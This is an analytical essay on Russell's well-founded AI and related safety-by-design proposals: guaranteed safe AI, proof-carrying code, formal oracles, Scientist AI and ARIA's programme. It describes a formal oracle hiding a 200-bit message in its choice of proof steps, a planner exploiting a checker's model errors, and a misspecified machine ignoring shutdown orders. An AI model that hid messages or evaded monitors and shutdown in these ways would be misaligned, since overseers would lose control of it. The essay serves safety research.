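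| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

This is a big advance in scale, and good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can make an assistant more useful. It is much weaker evidence about control, because the players had no off switch, the training and test houses came from the same collection, and the payoff counted correct blocks exactly. The researchers also tried rewarding PPO only for its own blocks, and warned that an assistant with this reward might stop the player from building in order to place the blocks itself. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that assistance-game systems were "still some distance away" from replacing products like ChatGPT.

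### Explicit and acquired goals

AssistanceZero is not well-founded AI, because a neural network produces its outputs in ways nobody has specified. Some of those outputs do have stated meanings, such as the probability that a given spot should hold a given type of block. Russell presents assistance games and well-founded AI as complementary. Assistance games are meant to give the machine the right kind of objective, and well-founded AI is meant to let people verify that it has one.

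A trained network may have goals that nobody wrote. Russell argues that language models learn to imitate people, who act on goals, and that the simplest way to imitate them is to acquire similar goals. He gives the example of AI systems that tried to persuade people to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine. The argument is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it. A network might instead represent the goals of many people and pursue them only while imitating those people. Engineers can't settle the question by reading the network's code.

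Understood parts help make an agent safe when its objective is explicit. The bug in Carey's example is one wrong character in a formula, which a reviewer could find and correct. Engineers could also check that the prior gives some probability to every harmful outcome they have listed, and prove that the machine will wait for permission under stated assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine must explicitly represent its uncertainty about human preferences to stay under the supervision of people who make mistakes. A probabilistic program can represent that uncertainty explicitly.

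These benefits depend on the system using the written objective to choose its actions. If developers use the objective only to train a network, the network may learn a different goal that leads to equally high scores in training. Reviewers may also fail to notice what an objective leaves out, such as well-being in the recommender's objective.

The hardest part is expressing human interests in terms the model contains. A machine can be uncertain only about things it can represent. In another of Carey's examples, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's model treats both as the same action. The machine predicts her choices perfectly, passes a test meant to detect faulty models, and then performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the machine ignores every order to shut down. Similarly, a recommender whose model has no variable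 for well-being can't assign any probability to the hypothesis that people care about it.

The model may also change after people have written the objective. Suppose a household robot has a penalty for `touches(robot, person)` and later learns a better model of its surroundings. If the new model has no `person`, the program will fail with an error. If it keeps the name but applies it only to people who are upright, the program will run without warning, and the penalty will no longer apply when the robot bumps into someone asleep on the floor. Engineers could keep a set of labelled scenes and check after every revision that the penalty still applies in the right ones, but they would have to do this for every term in the objective.

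## How the proposal compares with guaranteed safe AI and provably safe systems

The household robot's penalty for touching people was part of the program that chose its actions. Engineers could instead put the rule in a separate checker that blocks any action violating the rule, whatever kind of system proposed it. Several researchers want to make AI safe this way, and Russell has worked with some of them.

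Guaranteed safe AI and provably safe systems differ from well-founded AI mainly in which part must have understood semantics. In well-founded AI, that part is the agent. In guaranteed safe AI, the agent can be an ordinary neural network, as long as people understand the world model, the specification and the verifier that checks it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose provably safe systems, which require people to understand even less. People state a requirement, and then they only have to trust the proof that a program meets it and the hardware that checks the proof.

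### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Russell and 15 co-authors set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI's output took effect. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that, within the world model, the output meets the specification or the probability of breaking it is below some limit.

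Suppose an AI runs a power grid and proposes switching off a line for repairs. The world model describes how electricity would flow through the other lines and how much demand might vary. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to be below one in a million. If the verifier can prove this, the line is switched off, even if nobody knows why the AI chose it. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

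Dalrymple and his co-authors rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody understands |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models of their own |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
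| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

They put hand-written models, including probabilistic programs, at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. NET-VISA's developers built well-tested physics into their program, but they did not prove that the program follows from physical law, so it fits Level 3 better by these definitions. Programs written by language models could reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

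Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees start at Level 8. A sampling method that converges only in the long run, such as MCMC, is at Level 6. A tool like GuBPI, which computes guaranteed bounds, would be at Level 9. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

The main argument for checking an agent instead of understanding it is that the world model may be much simpler than the agent. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but nobody has written an explanation that short of how to play as well as the best programs. Russell could reply that a well-founded agent consists largely of a world model and a general planning method, so anyone who understands the model already understands much of the agent. Judging by chess, this leaves out a lot, because strong programs also need to judge which positions are promising, and in AlphaZero that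 knowledge is in a network's weights.

### Proof-carrying code and formal oracles

George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run a stranger's program. It works as follows:

1. The computer's owner publishes a rule, such as that programs may use only the memory assigned to them.
2. The programmer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
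3. The computer checks the proof against the program it received.
4. It runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The owner doesn't have to trust the programmer or even know who she is. If someone changes the program before it reaches the owner, either the proof fails or the changed program still obeys the rule.

People can use an AI they don't trust to search for proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Someone might need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 × 97 is right. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for people to inspect carefully.

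Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this from software to machines that act in the world. To stop a terrorist from using AI to make and spread a virus, they would have chips run only certified programs, DNA synthesisers make only sequences that come with a proof of safety, and drones fly only with such a proof. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. They would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

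They expect that the powerful programs running on this hardware will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy inside to verify easily. AI would discover an algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example: an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add into Python code, and his team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. A system built this way might look a lot like well-founded AI, except that people would need to understand only the requirement, not the code.

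The scheme also requires nearly everyone to use hardware that checks proofs, since anyone with an older chip could still run uncertified software. Russell suggests that certified software should be designed not to run on hardware that doesn't check proofs, which would give owners a reason to switch.

Russell has also proposed formal oracles, whose only job is to choose which mathematically valid step of reasoning to take next. An oracle may be a network that nobody understands, but the rules of inference prevent it from reaching a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. AlphaProof already works much like this when it writes proofs in Lean. He thinks such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and still very valuable, so they might offer a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and losing control of it.

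His claim that an oracle can't lie or manipulate people is too strong. If a proof has 100 steps and the oracle can choose among four valid options at each, its choices can carry 200 bits, enough for a hidden message of 25 characters. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the framework, recommends also proving that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for questions with a single correct answer, but most design problems have many. An oracle's conclusions can also be false if its premises are false, and people can use true conclusions to do harm.

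### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal and another co-author of the framework, wants to build a system that explains the world but has no goals and takes no actions. He calls it Scientist AI. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

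Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent and predicts that a new drug will harm one patient in 10,000. A rival theory has a probability of 10 per cent and predicts harm to one patient in 20. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.5 per cent, or about fifty times what the more probable theory predicts. A Scientist AI could therefore act as a guardrail for another AI by blocking actions whose estimated risk is too high.

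In Scientist AI, a neural network would propose theories, and training would push it to propose each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The theories and probabilities would have defined meanings, but the network that produced them would not, which puts Scientist AI between guaranteed safe AI and ordinary deep learning. Dalrymple and his co-authors place the method at Level 2, or Level 4 if the theories pass further checks. They expect the network to approach the right probabilities as it gets larger or trains for longer. Even if they are right, a network of a given size may never propose the one theory that predicts a disaster.

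In 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a full account of the idea, and Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it. The account was a research plan and did not include a full-scale system to test.

### What ARIA set out to do and what it changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within limits people had agreed on. The programme had three technical areas:

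- tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs;
- machine learning, to train AI systems that help write the models, find the proofs and control machines in verifiable ways;
- applications, such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials.

He aimed for world models at Levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at Levels 7 to 9. He also cited Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason not to build a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world into the modelling language. AI systems and human experts would instead write that content together.

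The political aim was at least as ambitious. Dalrymple argued that rivals might agree to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world had adequate defences. They would have to believe that the defences would be ready in less than 15 years, and that AI restricted in this way would still yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade them.

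ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every team competing for the £18 million award. ARIA later cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and moved its applications to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

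Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. She adds that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The tools' purpose has widened to helping large numbers of AI agents verify software, hardware and scientific models as well as control systems. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says that under its current call for proposals, a separate team will attack each verified system, which is a sensible way to look for false assumptions behind a proof.

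ARIA abandoned its planned gatekeeper demonstrations before anyone could learn whether they would work, so its decision isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail. But the money has moved to problems where an accurate world model is easiest to write. A firewall deals mostly with other software, and people had already verified similar code in the seL4 kernel. The loss of hope for an agreement is more damaging to the original plan, which depended on one. The new plan also relies more on AI that ARIA doesn't control, and Ammann says it is an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

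### Where the guarantees could fail

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

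Defenders reply that a model can be cautious without being precise. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a model of human behaviour can allow a range of actions, and the verifier must then prove that the system is safe for every action in that range.

This can make a system too cautious to use. The car in the section on perception, travelling at 15 metres per second, takes three seconds to stop. If the model lets every pedestrian run in any direction at 3 metres per second, the car has to slow down whenever somebody is within about 9 metres of its path, which on most city streets is nearly all the time. The problem is worse in conversation, because if a person might do anything after reading a message, no message is provably safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe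 AI* asked how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would be covered if dangerous AI were used only on tasks with formally checkable answers.

Biology has easier and harder versions of the problem. A DNA synthesiser can reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens by comparing strings of letters, and engineers could verify that it does so. To reject every sequence that might be dangerous, it would need a model of how molecules cause disease. Dalrymple and his co-authors concede that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

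They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. In a comment on the essay, Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points, but he expects AI to become much better at mathematics at the same time as people face more powerful adversaries. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce, but it wouldn't supply missing measurements of human cells.

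This objection applies at least as strongly to well-founded AI, because an agent needs predictions precise enough to choose a good action, while a checker can work with cautious limits. ARIA's original thesis avoided the difficulty by requiring applications to be "known in principle", which excluded fields where scientists lack a solid shared understanding, but a general-purpose agent can't limit its problems in that way.

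A system can also meet its specification and still allow the harm the specification was meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They report that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been valid even though anyone could have guessed the code.

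One reply is that engineers can specify less. They can pair an advanced controller with a simple backup and prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the advanced controller's next few moves. For a car, they would specify that it can still stop in time, without having to define good driving. This helps when there is a safe state to return to, but there is none once an AI has published instructions for making a weapon. Defenders also point out that outsiders can read and criticise a formal specification, and that AI can search for cases the specification gets wrong. Well-founded AI has the same problem and can use the same remedies. Assistance games would also let the machine learn about harms nobody had listed, if its model could represent them.

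A proof also holds only of the model. Suppose that a system is provably safe in its world model, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system will then be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, the guarantee is 99.6 per cent for an hour but only about 92 per cent for a day. Because shorter periods give stronger guarantees, Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They would also monitor the system and switch to a backup if the world stopped matching the model.

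In a comment on the co-author's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. He is right about an unconditional guarantee, but this one is conditional on the model, and a monitor checks whether that condition still holds. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied to similar criticism that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. A monitor may still detect a problem too late if the first sign of it is the disaster.

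Well-founded AI has no better answer to this objection, but it may do less damage when the model is wrong. An AI that searches for plans the checker will accept can find plans that exploit the model's errors, as the warehouse robot's planner did with its shortcut. If nobody understands that AI, the checker is the only protection. With a well-founded agent, engineers could also find out which outcomes it was aiming for and correct its objective. The two approaches could be combined by having an independent checker review a well-founded agent's plans, though this would help little if both used the same faulty model.

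| Approach | Trusted | Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded AI | The agent's parts and the way they fit together | How the agent will behave | Its model fits the world, and its perception errs no more than in tests |
| Guaranteed safe AI | World model, specification and verifier | The AI's outputs meet the specification in the model, or a limit on the risk | The model covers every relevant effect, and the specification covers the harm |
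| Provably safe systems | Proof checker and secure hardware | Each program or device meets its specification | The specifications cover the harm, and no dangerous machine runs unchecked |
| Formal oracles | Rules of inference and proof checker | The conclusion follows from the premises | The premises are true, and people use the conclusion safely |
| Scientist AI | Its probabilities for stated claims | At most, that they approach the right values with enough training | Training has come close enough, and the theories include a good one |

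## How seriously researchers take its feasibility

Whether well-founded AI is feasible depends on what people want it to do. Systems with defined semantics might work well in narrow domains but never match the general capability of today's large networks, or they might match it too late to affect which systems companies build. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about well-founded AI, or about probabilistic programming as a route to general AI. The available evidence is what supporters say and publish, surveys on related questions, and remarks by critics who often had a different proposal in mind.

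Few researchers would dispute the narrow cases. NET-VISA is in regular use, and so are many simpler systems of the same kind. In AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a panel of senior researchers that included Russell wrote that logical solvers and probabilistic graphical models "play a key role in critical real-world applications". Graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, have many uses in medicine and robotics, and engineers use solvers to check computer hardware and communications protocols. The panel described the reasoning in some successful applications as superhuman, though solvers work only on problems that somebody has already written down formally.

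### Russell's project and its papers

Russell's AI2050 project aims at general capability. He planned it with his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia, who specialises in formal verification, and Alvin Cheung, who works on databases and tools that write programs. Russell told AI2050 that the project starts from the idea that a general-purpose system must have knowledge and be able to draw conclusions from it. If the project succeeds, he said, people will have "absolute confidence" that AI systems will continue to act in their interests, which is more than any proof could justify.

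The project description at AI2050 uses the example of LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers. An AI would need to know physics to invent LIGO, and it couldn't have learned that physics from earlier LIGOs, because there were none. This is a good argument that an inventor needs general knowledge, but a weaker one for probabilistic programs, because a language model can learn physics from textbooks, as LIGO's inventors did. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably a language model can use what it has read.

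The project is meant to combine probabilistic languages, a theory of agent design and formal verification. Schmidt Sciences' fellowship page on Stuart Russell lists five papers from 2023 and 2024, and only one is mainly about probabilistic programming. That paper addresses the difficulty of finding good proposals for sequential Monte Carlo. It presents SMCP3, a form of the method in which programmers can write the proposals as probabilistic programs.

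Three of the other papers concern neural networks. One is the study of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, and another is about why deep reinforcement learning succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. The third describes a network trained to repair programs by making small edits, each of which leaves a valid program. This is relevant to Russell's question about how a machine could improve a program gradually, though a network does the repairing. The fifth paper identifies what an agent has to know about its partners to coordinate with them.

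None of the five papers is mainly about formal verification or describes a complete agent, and neither Seshia nor Cheung is among the authors. So the list doesn't show that the project has combined its three ingredients, but it doesn't show that the project has failed or that Russell has changed his mind either. Fellowship pages are often incomplete, professors' papers tend to reflect their students' interests, and someone who wants to replace neural networks has good reason to study them. The papers are best read as useful research, some of it quite far from the stated aim.

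Other groups that build probabilistic programming systems have similar ambitions. One describes its work as "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI" in a statement on a page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026). The group hopes for systems that learn from one or a few unlabelled examples, work with new sensors without retraining, and report how uncertain they are. It says this would be far more valuable than today's deep learning "if we're right". The statement links to MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, which developed Gen. The group has relevant expertise and thinks general capability is possible, but it is describing hopes for its own research programme, not results.

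### What the AAAI survey measured

The best-known evidence about the wider field is the survey that accompanied the AAAI report. It had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. The results most relevant to Russell's proposal were:

| What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|
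| Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| The smallest share of symbolic techniques that would be enough for human-level reasoning | 61.8% said at least half |
| New neural network architectures, as a way to make AI trustworthy | 77% said important or very important |
| Understandable models instead of neural networks, for the same purpose | 61% said important or very important |

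The first result received the most attention. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported it along with Russell's comment that investing so heavily in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the systems, had seemed "misplaced" to him. But someone who doubts that scaling is enough might think AI needs a better network, a new way to learn from experience, or something nobody has thought of. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought current systems struggled with long-term planning and lacked continual learning and structured memory of past events. Developers could try to add all of these to a neural network.

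Symbolic techniques, which work with explicit statements and rules, are closer to what Russell wants. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* said that most AAAI members thought human-level AI would need a "heavy dose" of them. That majority was 61.8 per cent of the respondents who chose to answer the questions about reasoning. Only about 55 per cent did, so it represents roughly 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. AAAI also has a long tradition of research on logic and planning, so its members are probably more sympathetic to symbolic methods than machine-learning researchers in general.

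Even these respondents weren't necessarily asking for proofs, since someone could want half of an AI to be symbolic and still accept rules that usually work. Only 37.4 per cent thought that a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, and 23.7 per cent thought it needs a formal system and a solver.

The 61 per cent who favoured understandable models come closest to endorsing a replacement for neural networks, but the accompanying chapter's examples of such models are simple statistical methods like linear regression. These methods can be a sensible choice for predicting a hospital patient's risk of pneumonia, but nobody expects linear regression to become a general-purpose agent. Respondents could support several approaches, and more of them supported new neural architectures than understandable models.

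The survey is also dated, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the recent jump in benchmark scores. Those scores may have changed many respondents' views about scaling, but are less likely to have changed their views about proof. The closest question about timing was whether researchers would soon solve the problem of trustworthiness, and around 60 per cent of respondents disagreed that they would.

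Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and for combining networks with symbolic reasoning. Russell has said that some people use the name "neuro-symbolic" for the sort of technology he has in mind. But many neuro-symbolic systems, such as AlphaProof, use an unexplained network to make important choices, so someone who supports combining the two methods doesn't necessarily support building an agent that people fully understand.

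### Safety by design as a research priority

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats "guaranteed safety by design" as worth funding without assuming it will probably work. It is one of six topics in the section on building safe systems, alongside more conventional ones such as choosing training data and making networks harder to attack. It covers compositional verification, world models with formal guarantees, and methods for turning what a network has learned into verified code.

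They use an example to show how much the last of these might achieve. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother. An AI might likewise be able to turn only part of its knowledge into code that people can verify. Song and colleagues suggest that guarantees for some parts of a system would still be useful, because people would then have less to control by other means.

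More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference that led to the document, and the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that the idea is respectable, but it isn't independent, since Russell, Tegmark and Bengio were all on the eight-person committee that wrote the first draft. The document doesn't estimate the chance that any of its research priorities will succeed, and says only that continued work on quantitative guarantees "may help" to make them practical.

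### Sceptics and concessions

Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, disagrees with him about how much is still missing for AGI. According to Russell's 2024 talk, Norvig thinks the field already has the basic template, as the Wright brothers had the basic template for an aeroplane. If Norvig is right, nobody needs well-founded AI to reach general capability, although it might still be safer.

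Later in the same talk, Russell used a joke about aviation to answer companies that say they can't comply with rules requiring confident claims about safety. He imagined an industry that gave up on engines and bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers. When the regulator pointed out that the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, the companies lobbied Congress and got the regulations abolished. His point was that if developers can't make confident claims about safety, that's because of the technology they chose, and the public shouldn't have to accept it. This is a fair argument about regulation, but it doesn't show that the alternative is feasible, because in his story somebody had already flown an aeroplane, whereas nobody has yet built a well-founded AI with anything like general capability.

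Other machine-learning researchers doubt both current language models and Russell's alternative. Sutton, who wants systems that learn from their own experience, opposes building in assumptions about objects. Russell said he agreed with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, that language models might be a detour on the way to AGI. But LeCun has for years advised researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of "energy-based" ones, which score how well a prediction fits without turning the scores into probabilities. His main reason is that computing proper probabilities over everything a camera might see next is intractable. This objection is serious for models of raw images but less so for Russell's design, in which a network would handle the images and the probability model would deal with a much smaller set of objects and events.

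Many alignment researchers also seem pessimistic about Russell's agenda, though the evidence is informal. One reason is that he is much more sceptical of deep learning than most of them, so they worry that his methods won't apply to the systems companies build. Named critics have mostly addressed related proposals. Yudkowsky's organisation objected to assistance games, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds objected to guaranteed safe AI. None of these critics estimated how likely well-founded AI is to succeed.

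Russell himself said in the 2024 talk that "we are missing many basic concepts" needed for AGI, and this applies to his own route to it. He also conceded, when discussing assistance games, that nothing was ready to replace ChatGPT. Assistance games have a working demonstration in Minecraft, while well-founded AI has no comparable demonstration of a general-purpose assistant.

The AAAI chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell led with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, leaves two of the central questions open. The first is whether designers can make AI modular, with clear requirements for each component. The second is whether formal verification of safety is possible, "or is this hopeless in the age of neural networks?" Russell clearly hopes verification is possible, but the chapter gives no evidence either way.

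He doesn't expect the companies to switch soon, either. Before the 2026 summit in India, he told Hindustan Times that it was "probably not the place" to convince companies and research institutes to try a different technical approach. In the same interview, he put the investment in current AI at trillions of dollars. ARIA's £59 million programme is less than 0.01% of one trillion dollars.

### New institutions and the time available

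At the end of his 2024 talk, Russell called for an international association for AI safety, a research institute with global scale and funding, and companies that would produce provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's developers. The association came first, as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in February 2025 with 700 people attending in person. It brings researchers together, but its existence is little evidence of whether any particular design will work.

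The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is closer to the institute he described, though nothing suggests it is on the same scale. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want to define safety properties in advance and invent mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before a system goes into use. They also plan to study whether the guarantees still hold when people combine these mechanisms into larger systems, and to prove which goals are impossible.

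These aims overlap considerably with Russell's, especially on composition. But RESI isn't committed to probabilistic programs, or to building the AI itself from understood parts. A cryptographic mechanism can protect people from a participant whose inner workings they know nothing about, so RESI's guarantees might come from mechanisms placed around an ordinary neural network. RESI lists modular architectures only as one possible direction, and it had not yet settled the topics of its working groups. Its founding shows that accomplished theorists think safety by design deserves their time, but it doesn't show that they have chosen well-founded AI as the way to achieve it.

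RESI takes as its model the history of cryptography, in which people kept breaking codes until researchers replaced them with systems based on precise definitions and proofs. The comparison is encouraging because security also seemed vague until somebody defined it. However, cryptographers mostly define security in terms of messages and computations, which are already mathematical objects, and a requirement like "does not help a terrorist" is much harder to put in those terms.

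RESI is unusual in directly addressing whether its approach is fast enough. It says "It has to be", and argues that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions. Cryptography's record gives this claim mixed support. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, and ordinary people began using encrypted websites in the mid-1990s. A similar schedule starting now would put the key definitions in the mid-2030s and widespread use a decade later. Russell has suggested that AGI could arrive within four years, and ARIA has changed its plans because AI advanced faster than it expected.

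RESI hopes to speed up its work by using advanced AI to test definitions and write proofs, and it expects partial results to help current systems. Both hopes are reasonable, but the companies building larger networks can use the same AI to speed up their own research, which may leave RESI less time to finish.
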